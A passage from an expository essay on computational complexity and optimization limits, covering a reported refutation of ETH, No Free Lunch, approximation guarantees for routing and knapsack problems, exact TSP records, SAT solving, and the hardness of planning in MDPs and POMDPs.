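where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to lead an independent examination, but warned that their involvement was not a certification. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an 18-page elementary proof of their own, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

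The puzzle with three switches illustrates one of OpenAI's methods, which counts valid settings without listing them. Five settings are valid. The two rules share switch 2, so we can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. Counting on as 1 and off as 0, Dias and Lima replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. At *T* = 0 this is the original puzzle. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits in two and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For values in between, the same formula gives 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. Its height and slope at *T* = 1 are enough to calculate the 5 at *T* = 0. In larger puzzles the line becomes a more complicated curve, and much of the work is calculating its rates of change.

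The savings appear only for enormous puzzles. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof and found that, for puzzles with a bounded number of rules per switch, it guarantees no improvement on trying every setting until the number of switches and rules, written in binary, is more than a billion digits long. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and estimated that it would overtake older ways of counting solutions at about 2<sup>420</sup> rules, even for puzzles with only one rule per switch. The 10<sup>120</sup> operations that Lloyd estimated for the whole universe would not be enough to read that many rules.

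The loss of ETH matters for premise 3 mainly because so many hardness results assumed it. For example, *Cluster Editing* is the problem of sorting a network into separate groups with at most *k* changes to its links. Researchers had used ETH to rule out algorithms for this problem whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now derives such an algorithm from the new results.

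Many other bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. It is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT puzzle of size *s* into another problem of size about *s*<sup>*b*</sup>. Brunner and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture holds, no algorithm solves that other problem at size *m* in 2<sup>*m*<sup>1/*b*−ε</sup></sup> steps, for any ε > 0. For the shortest round trip through *n* points on a flat map, *b* is 2, so the conjecture rules out exponents that grow clearly more slowly than √*n* but still allows algorithms much faster than 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

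### When the objective is a black box

Some limits can be proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. Suppose an agent can learn about an objective only by trying inputs and seeing their scores, where each input consists of *d* numbers between 0 and 1. The agent also knows that the objective has slope at most 1, meaning that changing every number by at most *h* changes the score by at most *h*. How many inputs must it try to be sure of getting within 0.01 of the best score?

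Dividing the range of each number into 50 equal parts splits the space of inputs into 50<sup>*d*</sup> small cubes with sides of 0.02. Suppose every input the agent tries scores 0. If it tries fewer than 50<sup>*d*</sup> inputs, including its final answer, it leaves the inside of at least one cube untested. The objective could be 0 everywhere except in that cube, where it rises at slope 1 from the faces to a peak of 0.01 at the centre. The agent would still see only scores of 0, and its answer would be 0.01 below the best. So no method can guarantee an answer closer than 0.01 to the best score with fewer than 50<sup>*d*</sup> trials.

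Trying the centre of every cube is enough to come within 0.01, since no input is more than 0.01 from the nearest centre. Exhaustive grid search is therefore essentially the best possible method. It takes about 10<sup>34</sup> trials with 20 numbers and more than 10<sup>120</sup> with 71. Randomness doesn't help much, because an agent that tries half as many inputs will miss a randomly placed peak at least half the time.

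Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed this kind of analysis in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983). They also showed how much depends on what the agent knows about the objective. Suppose it has a single hill, with no dips on the straight line between any two points on the surface (mathematicians call such a function concave), and that each trial reveals the slope as well as the score. The agent can try the centre of gravity of the region where the peak might be. The slope there rules out everything on the downhill side, which is always at least 37% of the region. Repeating this about 200 times comes within 0.01 of the best score with 20 numbers, instead of 10<sup>34</sup> times. (Calculating each centre of gravity is a lot of work in itself, but the agent needs very few trials.)

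Without that assumption, even recognising a local optimum can be hard. For the objective 3*xy* − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *y*<sup>2</sup>, where *x* and *y* can't be negative, raising either variable alone from zero lowers the score, but raising both to *t* increases it by *t*<sup>2</sup>. So zero is not a local optimum, although testing one variable at a time would suggest that it is. With many variables, there are exponentially many combinations that might improve the score when raised together. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether some small change improves on a given point is NP-hard for quadratic objectives like this one.

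### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more sweeping result about black boxes in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set *X* of candidates and a finite set *Y* of possible scores. An algorithm tries one new candidate at a time, and may use all the scores so far to choose the next. Let *d*<sub>*m*</sub> be the list of scores from its first *m* trials. For any two algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and any such list,

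Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>),

where the sum runs over every possible objective *f* from *X* to *Y*. If all objectives are equally likely, then, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any particular list of scores. An algorithm that moves towards high scores does no better on average than one that moves towards low scores.

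The result follows from counting objectives. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, a list of *m* scores determines which *m* candidates it tried and what each one scored. The other candidates can still have any scores. So exactly |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−*m*</sup> objectives produce that list, whichever algorithm is searching. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of such algorithms, so the result holds for it too.

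Nearly all of the objectives in this average are patternless tables in which one candidate's score gives no information about any other's. Real objectives rarely are. For a round of 20 customers, the lengths of all 2.4 billion billion orders follow from just 210 distances between places. Shuffling those lengths at random among the orders would almost never produce a table that matches a possible map. Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved in 2001 that the theorem holds for a narrower set of objectives only if every such shuffle of every objective in the set is also in the set. The set of objectives that come from maps does not meet this condition, so one routing algorithm can be better than another on average over all maps.

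*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* accepts that practical problems have structure, but uses the theorem to rule out a hypothetical machine that solves every computational problem optimally. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it counts trials by an algorithm that knows nothing about the objective except the results of those trials. It does not apply to a machine that reads the map and calculates, as the driver did when she found the best of 10<sup>20</sup> routes.

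### Hard puzzles and chaotic solvers

Worst-case theorems do not explain why one puzzle is harder than another of the same size. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, approached this by turning the switches into continuous quantities. Switch *i* has a value *s*<sub>*i*</sub> between −1 (off) and 1 (on). For a rule *m* that mentions *k* switches, they define

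*K*<sub>*m*</sub> = 2<sup>−*k*</sup> Π (1 − *c*<sub>*mi*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *c*<sub>*mi*</sub> is 1 if turning switch *i* on satisfies the rule, −1 if turning it off does, and 0 if the rule doesn't mention it. *K*<sub>*m*</sub> is zero exactly when the rule is satisfied. The values then slide downhill on a landscape whose height is the weighted sum of the squares of all the *K*<sub>*m*</sub>. The weight of each rule grows for as long as the rule remains unsatisfied, which gradually tilts the landscape and stops the solver from getting stuck in a local optimum.

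When there are few rules per switch, the values settle smoothly into a solution. Above a certain density of rules, they move chaotically until the solver reaches a solution. The boundaries between starting points that lead to different groups of solutions also become fractal, so a tiny change at the start can send the solver to a different solution. *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems* (2016) measures a puzzle's hardness by how quickly trajectories escape the chaos. Among puzzles with the same number of switches and rules, hardness varies widely and roughly follows a lognormal distribution.

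This gives a way to grade individual puzzles, but it doesn't show that the same puzzles would be hard for every other algorithm. In 2010, Federico Ricci-Tersenghi discussed puzzles in which each rule specifies whether the number of its switches that are on must be odd or even. Methods that make local changes can get badly stuck on these, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves them in polynomial time.

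Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai also found that their solver needs only a polynomial amount of continuous time. This doesn't make 3-SAT easy, because the height of the landscape can fluctuate exponentially. A physical device would have to handle those extremes, and a digital simulation would have to follow them in very small steps. The chaos doesn't support premise 4 either, because the solver has the complete puzzle from the start and only has to compute the solution.

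## How close to the best solution can one get at reasonable cost?

How close a fast algorithm can get to the optimum depends on the problem, even among NP-hard problems. Some have fast algorithms that are guaranteed to come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. For others, no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to come anywhere near it unless P equals NP. An approximation guarantee, as this is called, has to hold for every instance, so an algorithm often does much better than its guarantee.

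Knapsack problems are at the easy end. Suppose a courier can carry 10 kg and has five parcels to choose from.

| Parcel | Weight | Fee | Fee in whole dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 kg | $50.00 | 50 |
| B | 5 kg | $31.00 | 31 |
| C | 3 kg | $27.99 | 27 |
| D | 3 kg | $26.98 | 26 |
| E | 4 kg | $26.97 | 26 |

The best load is C, D and E, which earns $81.94. With many parcels and fees in exact cents, finding the best load could take a very long time, so the courier ignores the cents. For each total from 0 to 160 whole dollars, she records the lightest set of parcels that earns it. She builds this list one parcel at a time, checking whether the new parcel gives a lighter way to reach each total. The highest total she can reach with a set weighing no more than 10 kg is $81, from A and B. A and B earn exactly $81.00, so ignoring the cents cost her 94 cents, or about 1.1%.

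Rounding down takes less than a dollar off each parcel's fee, so the courier loses less than $5 in all. The best load earns at least $50 because A fits on its own, so her earnings are always within 10% of the best. For *n* parcels and an allowed loss of a fraction *ε*, she should round each fee down to a multiple of *ε* times the largest fee, divided by *n*. Finding a load then takes at most about *n*<sup>3</sup>/*ε* steps. With 100 parcels and a loss of at most 1%, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. A loss of at most one part in a million would take about 17 minutes. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published the first scheme of this kind in 1975.

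### Guarantees for delivery rounds

Routing is harder to approximate. If the distances can be any numbers, coming within any polynomial factor of the shortest round trip is NP-hard, as Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020) note in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*. (TSP is the travelling salesman problem, the usual name for finding the shortest round trip.) The proof uses a map on which some pairs of towns have no road between them. Deciding whether a round trip can visit every town once by road is NP-hard. If every existing road is given a length of 1 and every missing road an enormous length, an algorithm that came within even a factor of a million of the shortest round trip would have to avoid the missing roads whenever possible, so its route would show whether such a trip exists.

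Real distances make a guarantee possible, because a detour through a third place is never shorter than going direct. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently used this to devise a method that always finds a round at most 50% longer than the best. On the dispatcher's map, the method starts with the shortest network that connects every place, which is 23 km long and has five links: depot to A, A to B, depot to C, C to D, and D to E. It then finds the places where an odd number of links meet and joins them in pairs, using the least total length. Here those places are B and E, which have one link each, so the method adds the 20 km link between them. The resulting round is 43 km, which is the global optimum.

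The guarantee comes from comparing each part with the best round. Removing one leg from that round leaves a network that still connects every place, so the shortest such network is no longer than the round. The best round also visits the odd places in some order. Neighbours in that order can be paired in two ways, and the shorter pairing is at most half the length of the round. The two parts together are therefore at most one and a half times the optimum. If the resulting walk visits a place twice, the van can skip the second visit without driving further.

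Nobody improved on this guarantee for general distances for over forty years. Karlin and colleagues then replaced the shortest network with one drawn at random from a carefully chosen distribution, and proved that the expected length is less than (1.5 − 10<sup>-36</sup>) times the optimum. If the best round were as long as the diameter of the observable universe, this would lower the bound by about a nanometre. But Karlin and colleagues know of no example on which their algorithm averages more than 4/3 of the optimum, so it may perform better than they could prove.

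The guarantee can be improved only up to a point, because coming within a factor of 123/122 of the best solution, or about 0.8%, is also NP-hard. But for points on a flat map with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found schemes in the 1990s that come as close as one likes in polynomial time. So a small change in which distances a problem allows can determine whether a tight guarantee exists.

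### A limit at seven eighths

Suppose each rule in a 3-SAT puzzle mentions three different switches, and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. A rule fails only if all three switches are in the wrong position, so setting every switch by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average. A simple refinement of this method always satisfies at least that fraction. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, such as 88%, even for puzzles in which some setting satisfies every rule.

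The number comes from parity rules, the odd-or-even rules that Gaussian elimination handles quickly. That method fails if even a few of the rules conflict. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some setting satisfies almost all the parity rules from puzzles in which no setting satisfies much more than half. A parity rule with three switches translates into four ordinary rules, and any setting that breaks the parity rule breaks exactly one of the four. If half the parity rules fail, then, an eighth of the ordinary rules fail. An algorithm that always did noticeably better than seven eighths would be able to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. (Puzzles in which every rule can hold need a further argument.)

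### The practical record

Guarantees describe the worst case, and people who solve large routing problems usually do far better. In 2025 a team including Helsgaun found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no tour is even one second shorter. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at about 2 × 10<sup>367,308</sup>. The page also quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which would be true only if the laptop had to check every route.

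The bars problem is the largest solved exactly on a road map. Helsgaun, Chvátal and colleagues (2009) had already certified the solution to a slightly larger problem in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. Still larger problems have a gap between the best tour found and the proven lower limit, as the Sweden problem did in 2003. The star tours below come from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*.

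| Places to visit | Number | Largest possible excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean bars | 81,998 | none |
| "Cities" in the 2009 certificate | 85,900 | none |
| Stars | 109,399 | none |
| Towns of the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars | 265,637,087 | 0.023% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the gap for the world tour as 0.0474%. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives 0.0471% for a shorter tour that Helsgaun found in 2021. In October 2025, Yuichi Nagata cut another 44 metres from the tour, which is about 7.5 million km long, so the figure did not change. The lower limit dates from 2007, so the tour may be much closer than 0.0471% to the best possible.

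The number of stops on a tour is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* reports that the tour of 109,399 stars took about 128 days of computing time, and that a tour of 49,687 British pubs was much harder. The pub tour took roughly 250 years. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a problem with only 16,928 stops as still open. Its best known tour is 52,850 units long, and the proven lower bound is 52,838. Changing the problem can matter even more. Krupke and Perk (2026) report that, for tours that have to touch regions instead of points, earlier researchers had solved benchmarks exactly only up to 16 regions.

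### Proving a tour optimal without listing the others

The proofs start from an easier problem, in which each link between two stops gets a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision about whether the van uses it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the first rule: the fractions at each stop must add up to 2, because a van arrives once and leaves once. Minimising the total distance under such rules is a linear program. Every real tour satisfies the rules, so no tour can be shorter than the program's answer.

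For the dispatcher's five customers, the answer is only 24 km, made up of two separate loops, one joining the depot with A and B (21 km) and one joining C, D and E (3 km). Nobody could drive that as a single round, so we require at least two links to leave the group C, D and E, which every real round satisfies but these loops do not. At least two links already leave the pair A and B. The depot can supply only two of these four link-ends, so at least one link must run between the villages. With this rule added, the program's answer rises to 43 km, the length of the plan the dispatcher already has. This proves the plan optimal without checking the other 119 orders.

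Mathematicians call the extra rules cutting planes, because each cuts off some impossible solutions while keeping every real tour. In larger problems, the answer often contains links used half or a third of the time, and adding more rules eventually stops helping much. The solver then uses a method called branch-and-bound. It picks a link, splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't, and solves a separate linear program for each group. If a group's lower limit is at least as long as the best tour found so far, the solver discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group again.

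How well this method works depends on the splits. The Waterloo team's tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments needed 386,025 groups. For the Korean bars, they compared 16 splits each time before choosing one, and needed only 2,121 groups. The calculation still took about 44 years of processor time, and the team say they may have been lucky with this example. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (Cook, Helsgaun and colleagues, 2023) shows how to shrink the problem beforehand by removing links that provably belong to no optimal tour.

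### How satisfiability solvers learn

Programs for 3-SAT and similar puzzles avoid enumeration in another way. Suppose a solver has already set 47 switches and now turns on switch 1. One rule requires switch 2 to be on if switch 1 is on, another requires the same of switch 3, and a third forbids 2 and 3 from both being on. The solver follows these rules to a contradiction and traces it back to switch 1 alone, not the 47 earlier choices. It then adds the rule "switch 1 is off", which eliminates half of all possible settings at once. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of learning in the 1990s, and solvers based on it now handle planning problems with millions of switches and rules.

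In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a solver to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10<sup>2,355</sup> ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The solver ruled them all out in two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

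The same method can fail to prove something obvious, such as the fact that twenty-one pigeons can't each have a separate hole when there are only twenty holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, to prove this, the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. His theorem holds whether or not P equals NP, but it concerns only one style of proof, and a solver that can count can prove the same fact easily.

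### Why many real problems are easy, and some are not

Practical problems often have structure that an algorithm can use. From most customers on a delivery round, there are only a few plausible next stops, and the rules that describe a computer chip mostly connect neighbouring parts. To explain more generally why algorithms do well on practical problems, theorists have studied typical instances. Richard Karp showed in 1977 that when many points are scattered at random on a map, a dispatcher can almost always get close to the shortest route by dividing the map into small areas, solving each exactly and joining the pieces. But results of this kind depend heavily on how the points are assumed to be distributed, and real customers don't live at random places.

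Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses any instance, and then small random errors alter its numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average under these conditions. Klee and Minty constructed problems that make the simplex method slow, but those problems depend on very exact numbers, and slight errors remove the difficulty.

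René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved a similar result for knapsack problems in 2003. A solver can discard any set of items if another set is both lighter and more valuable. In the worst case, exponentially many sets remain, but if the values contain small random errors, the expected number is only polynomial. A haulier's estimates of value usually contain errors, though the theorem assumes that the errors in different items are independent.

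Cryptographers need the opposite, problems that are hard on almost every instance. The RSA system relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A computer multiplies two 125-digit primes in well under a millisecond, but when Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues recovered a pair of that size in 2020, they used about 2,700 years of processor-core time. NP-hardness is not enough to make a good code. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one based on the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, and Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. The instances they used had a hidden pattern that made them easy. (Factoring, by contrast, is probably not NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.)

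Random 3-SAT puzzles can be hard too, if they have about 4.27 rules per switch. With far fewer, a large puzzle almost always has a solution, and a solver usually finds one quickly. With many more, there is almost never a solution, and a solver reaches contradictions sooner. Near the threshold, proving that a puzzle with several hundred switches has no solution can take too long for a solver that can handle industrial puzzles with millions.

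### Neural networks, proteins and board games

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune until it gives the right answers on a set of examples. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three simple units can classify a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. The theorem concerns the smallest network that might do the job, which may have only one good setting or none, while a much larger network has many. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave standard image networks 50,000 pictures with random labels, and ordinary training still reached zero errors on those pictures. This is a global optimum, since no network can make fewer errors. However, random labels contain no information about new pictures, so the result was useless for what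 engineers usually want, which is good performance on new examples.

Protein folding shows a different way around a hardness theorem. In a simplified model, a protein is a string of two kinds of beads on a grid, and the best fold brings as many beads of one kind as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the critic Ramez Naam, who listed some cases of protein folding among real-life problems that are exponentially difficult. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in an international test with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

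AlphaFold was trained on the known structures of about 170,000 proteins, and it compares each new protein with its evolutionary relatives rather than searching for the best fold of an arbitrary string. Natural proteins are also unusual strings, because a protein that couldn't fold quickly into its working shape would be of little use to a cell. The strings that make the theorem true need not resemble natural proteins. AlphaFold is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, and it doesn't prove that the fold it predicts has the lowest possible energy.

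In board games, strong play came well before a complete solution, which is a proof of the outcome from the opening position if both sides play perfectly.

| Game | Possible positions | Program at or above champion level | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1994 | 2007, a draw |
| Othello | about 10<sup>28</sup> | 1997 | 2023, a draw |
| Chess | about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 1997 | no |
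| Go | about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> | 2016 | no |

Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers without examining most of its positions. Proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves, and the team had already worked out every ending with ten or fewer pieces. Hiroki Takizawa announced a solution of Othello in a preprint. Nobody knows how far the best chess and Go programs are from perfect play. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, still had a serious weakness in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs.

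### When "tractable" is too expensive

So far, problems that are hard in theory have often turned out to be manageable. Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, warns that a problem can also be tractable in theory but unmanageable in practice. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet pioneer of linear programming, hoped to use it to plan an economy. The planners would give each product a weight, then maximise the weighted total output with the resources available. This is tractable in theory because linear programming is in P.

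For *n* variables and *m* constraints, the best guarantee Shalizi cites for getting within *ε* of the optimum is a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> *n*<sup>2</sup> log(1/*ε*).

If *m* grows with *n*, this is roughly *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and calculating a single plan takes 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly 1,000 years.

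Accepting a less accurate plan saves little time, because accuracy affects computing time only logarithmically. Allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. The linear model also leaves out fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew whether it carries one crate or a hundred, and planners cannot schedule half a flight. Constraints like these generally make the problem intractable, not just slower to solve.

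Some readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be feasible. Cockshott's method starts from a list of desired outputs and repeatedly corrects an estimate of the resources needed. If each product uses only a few inputs directly, the work grows only in proportion to the number of products. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) accepts the calculation but objects that it calculates the resources needed for a plan someone has already chosen, and doesn't choose what to make or which method to use. A planner could instead settle for any plan above a set standard, but Shalizi suspects that this is no easier, since the planner could keep raising the standard until reaching the optimum. Shalizi also doubts that many processors could easily share the work, unless the economy split into nearly separate parts.

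Shalizi described the obstacle as one of scale, not principle, and larger programs have since become feasible. In April 2023 Google's solver PDLP used 1,000 machines to handle a linear program with 3.5 billion variables, more than a quarter the size of the imagined Soviet plan. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of StarHorse Tour* used the result as the lower limit on the length of its tour of 265 million stars. By Shalizi's formula, the desktop computer would need about 13 years for a program of that size, and 1,000 such machines would need five days if they shared the work perfectly. PDLP shares the work well because each step mainly multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers, and different machines can process different parts of the table.

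This weakens Shalizi's estimate of 1,000 years, but it doesn't show that a planner could have used PDLP. The number of steps PDLP needs varies greatly between problems, and the star program may be unusually favourable. The researchers also needed only a lower limit on the length of the star tour, which an approximate solution can supply rigorously. An economic plan that only approximately respects its constraints, however, might assign the same steel to two factories. The figure of 1,000 places was also deliberately low for such a large country. A million places would mean 12 trillion variables, over 3,000 times as many as in the star program, and the planners would first have to decide how much each product was worth in each place.

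## How hard is it to plan over a long or endless future?

Planning over a long future is easy if the world has few possible states and the agent can always see the current one. It becomes intractable when there are too many states to list, or when the agent can't see the current one. If the future is also endless, some planning problems are undecidable.

### Dynamic programming with chance

The driver who found the best of 10<sup>20</sup> routes knew where every road led, but an agent can still work backwards when chance affects what happens next, by averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose the dispatcher's van is either sound or worn. Driving a sound van earns $100 for the day, but there is an even chance that it will be worn by the next morning. Driving a worn van earns $40, and the van stays worn. A day in the garage earns nothing and makes the van sound again. This problem is a Markov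 decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state.

The dispatcher starts with the last day, when a sound van is worth $100 and a worn one $40. With two days left, driving a sound van earns $100 now and an average of $70 tomorrow, or $170 in all. A worn van would earn $80 if she drove it on both days, but $100 if she repaired it first. So she should repair a worn van unless it is the last day. With three days left, the same calculation gives $235 for a sound van and $170 for a worn one. In general,

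*V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′)],

where *V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) is the best expected total from state *s* with *k* steps left, *r* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.

With 1,000 states, ten actions and 120 steps, this takes 120 × 1,000 × 10 × 1,000, or about 10<sup>9</sup>, multiplications. A computer could finish in about a second, even though there are 10<sup>120</sup> plans, as many as the whole universe could have checked by Lloyd's estimate. The result is a complete policy, which is a table that gives an action for each state at each step, and it is the best of the 10<sup>120,000</sup> such tables.

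Planning over an endless future needn't be harder than planning over a finite one. The dispatcher's rule of repairing the van whenever it is worn never changes, and it earns about $67 a day in the long run. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) notes that polynomial-time methods exist for finite horizons and for endless ones, whether judged by discounted or average reward. It also proves that these problems are among the hardest in P, so dividing the work among many processors probably wouldn't make solving them dramatically faster.

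### Too many states to list

These methods take polynomial time in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the world. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. Four hundred parcels, each delivered or not, give more than 10<sup>120</sup> states, so writing even one number for each state would exceed Lloyd's estimate.

For large worlds, researchers therefore list the facts and the rules by which actions change them. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) show that, with such a short description and an endless horizon, even finding an approximately optimal policy is EXP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that some of those problems are not in P, so this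 part of premise 3 doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

It is still a worst-case result. A firm with 400 vans also has 2<sup>400</sup> states, but if each van has its own garage, the dispatcher can solve the two-state problem once and apply the answer to every van. If the vans share a few garages, repairing one means making another wait, so the dispatcher can no longer plan for each van separately. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that problems of this kind, known as restless bandits, are PSPACE-hard. Peter Whittle had proposed a simple rule for them in 1988, which ranks the vans by how much each would gain from a repair. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved in 1990 that, under certain conditions, the loss per van from using this rule approaches zero as the fleet and the number of garages grow together.

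### When the agent can't see the state

Now suppose the dispatcher can't tell whether her single van is worn, and finds out what it has earned only at the end of the month. She has to act on the probability *p* that it is worn. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent gets imperfect signals of the state, or none.

On the last day, driving earns 100 − 60*p* dollars on average. With two days left, driving on both earns 170 − 90*p* and repairing first earns 100, so she should repair the van first if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%. Plotted against *p*, the best value with two days left is the higher of two straight lines.

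The number of lines can grow very quickly when there are more steps and signals to react to. Each policy gives one line, so two actions and two possible signals give up to 128 lines for three steps and 2<sup>31</sup> for five. A planner can drop any line that is never the highest, but *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) notes that exponentially many may remain.

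Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. If the agent receives no signals, the problem is NP-complete, which means the same for NP. They also found that an agent with polynomial memory and polynomial time at each step most likely could not follow an optimal policy in every POMDP, even after unlimited preparation. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) proves that the problem remains PSPACE-hard for agents that sometimes see the true state. The proof uses a construction that reveals the state half the time.

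Finding a policy close to the best can be just as hard. Lusena and colleagues prove this for agents that receive no signals by turning a 3-SAT puzzle with *m* rules into a planning problem. One rule is chosen at random, and the agent sets the switches one by one and wins if the setting satisfies that rule. Since the rule is hidden from her, she can be sure of winning only with a setting that satisfies every rule. If no setting does, her chance of winning is at most 1 − 1/*m*.

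They then chain *m*<sup>2</sup> rounds together and pay the agent only if she wins every one. If the puzzle has a solution, she can still win for certain. If it doesn't, her chance is at most

(1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*m*<sup>2</sup></sup> ≤ e<sup>−*m*</sup>.

With 20 rules, that means 400 rounds and a chance of less than one in 800 million. A fast algorithm that always came within some fixed fraction of the best score could tell the two cases apart for all large puzzles, so if one existed, P would equal NP. With signals, P would equal PSPACE if a fast algorithm could always estimate the best achievable score to within a fixed fraction.

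Another of their results concerns stationary policies, which choose each action from the latest signal alone. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always find a stationary policy that does even as well as the average one. The proof uses problems in which a policy earns 1 if it solves a whole puzzle and 0 otherwise, so if the puzzle has a solution, only perfect policies reach the average. A problem that gives partial credit need not be this hard. For example, delivering 399 parcels out of 400 is worth nearly as much as delivering them all.

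Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms can come close to the best score on many instances. They also mention an exception that Dmitri Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko found in 1996. A fast algorithm can come within any chosen margin of the best score if each signal leaves only a fixed number of possible states and the score is the probability of reaching a goal.

Exact planning remains very limited in practice. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) presents a solver for agents that also don't know which of several worlds they are in. The solver beat the existing tools, but its longest solved horizon was seven steps.

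### Endless horizons and undecidability

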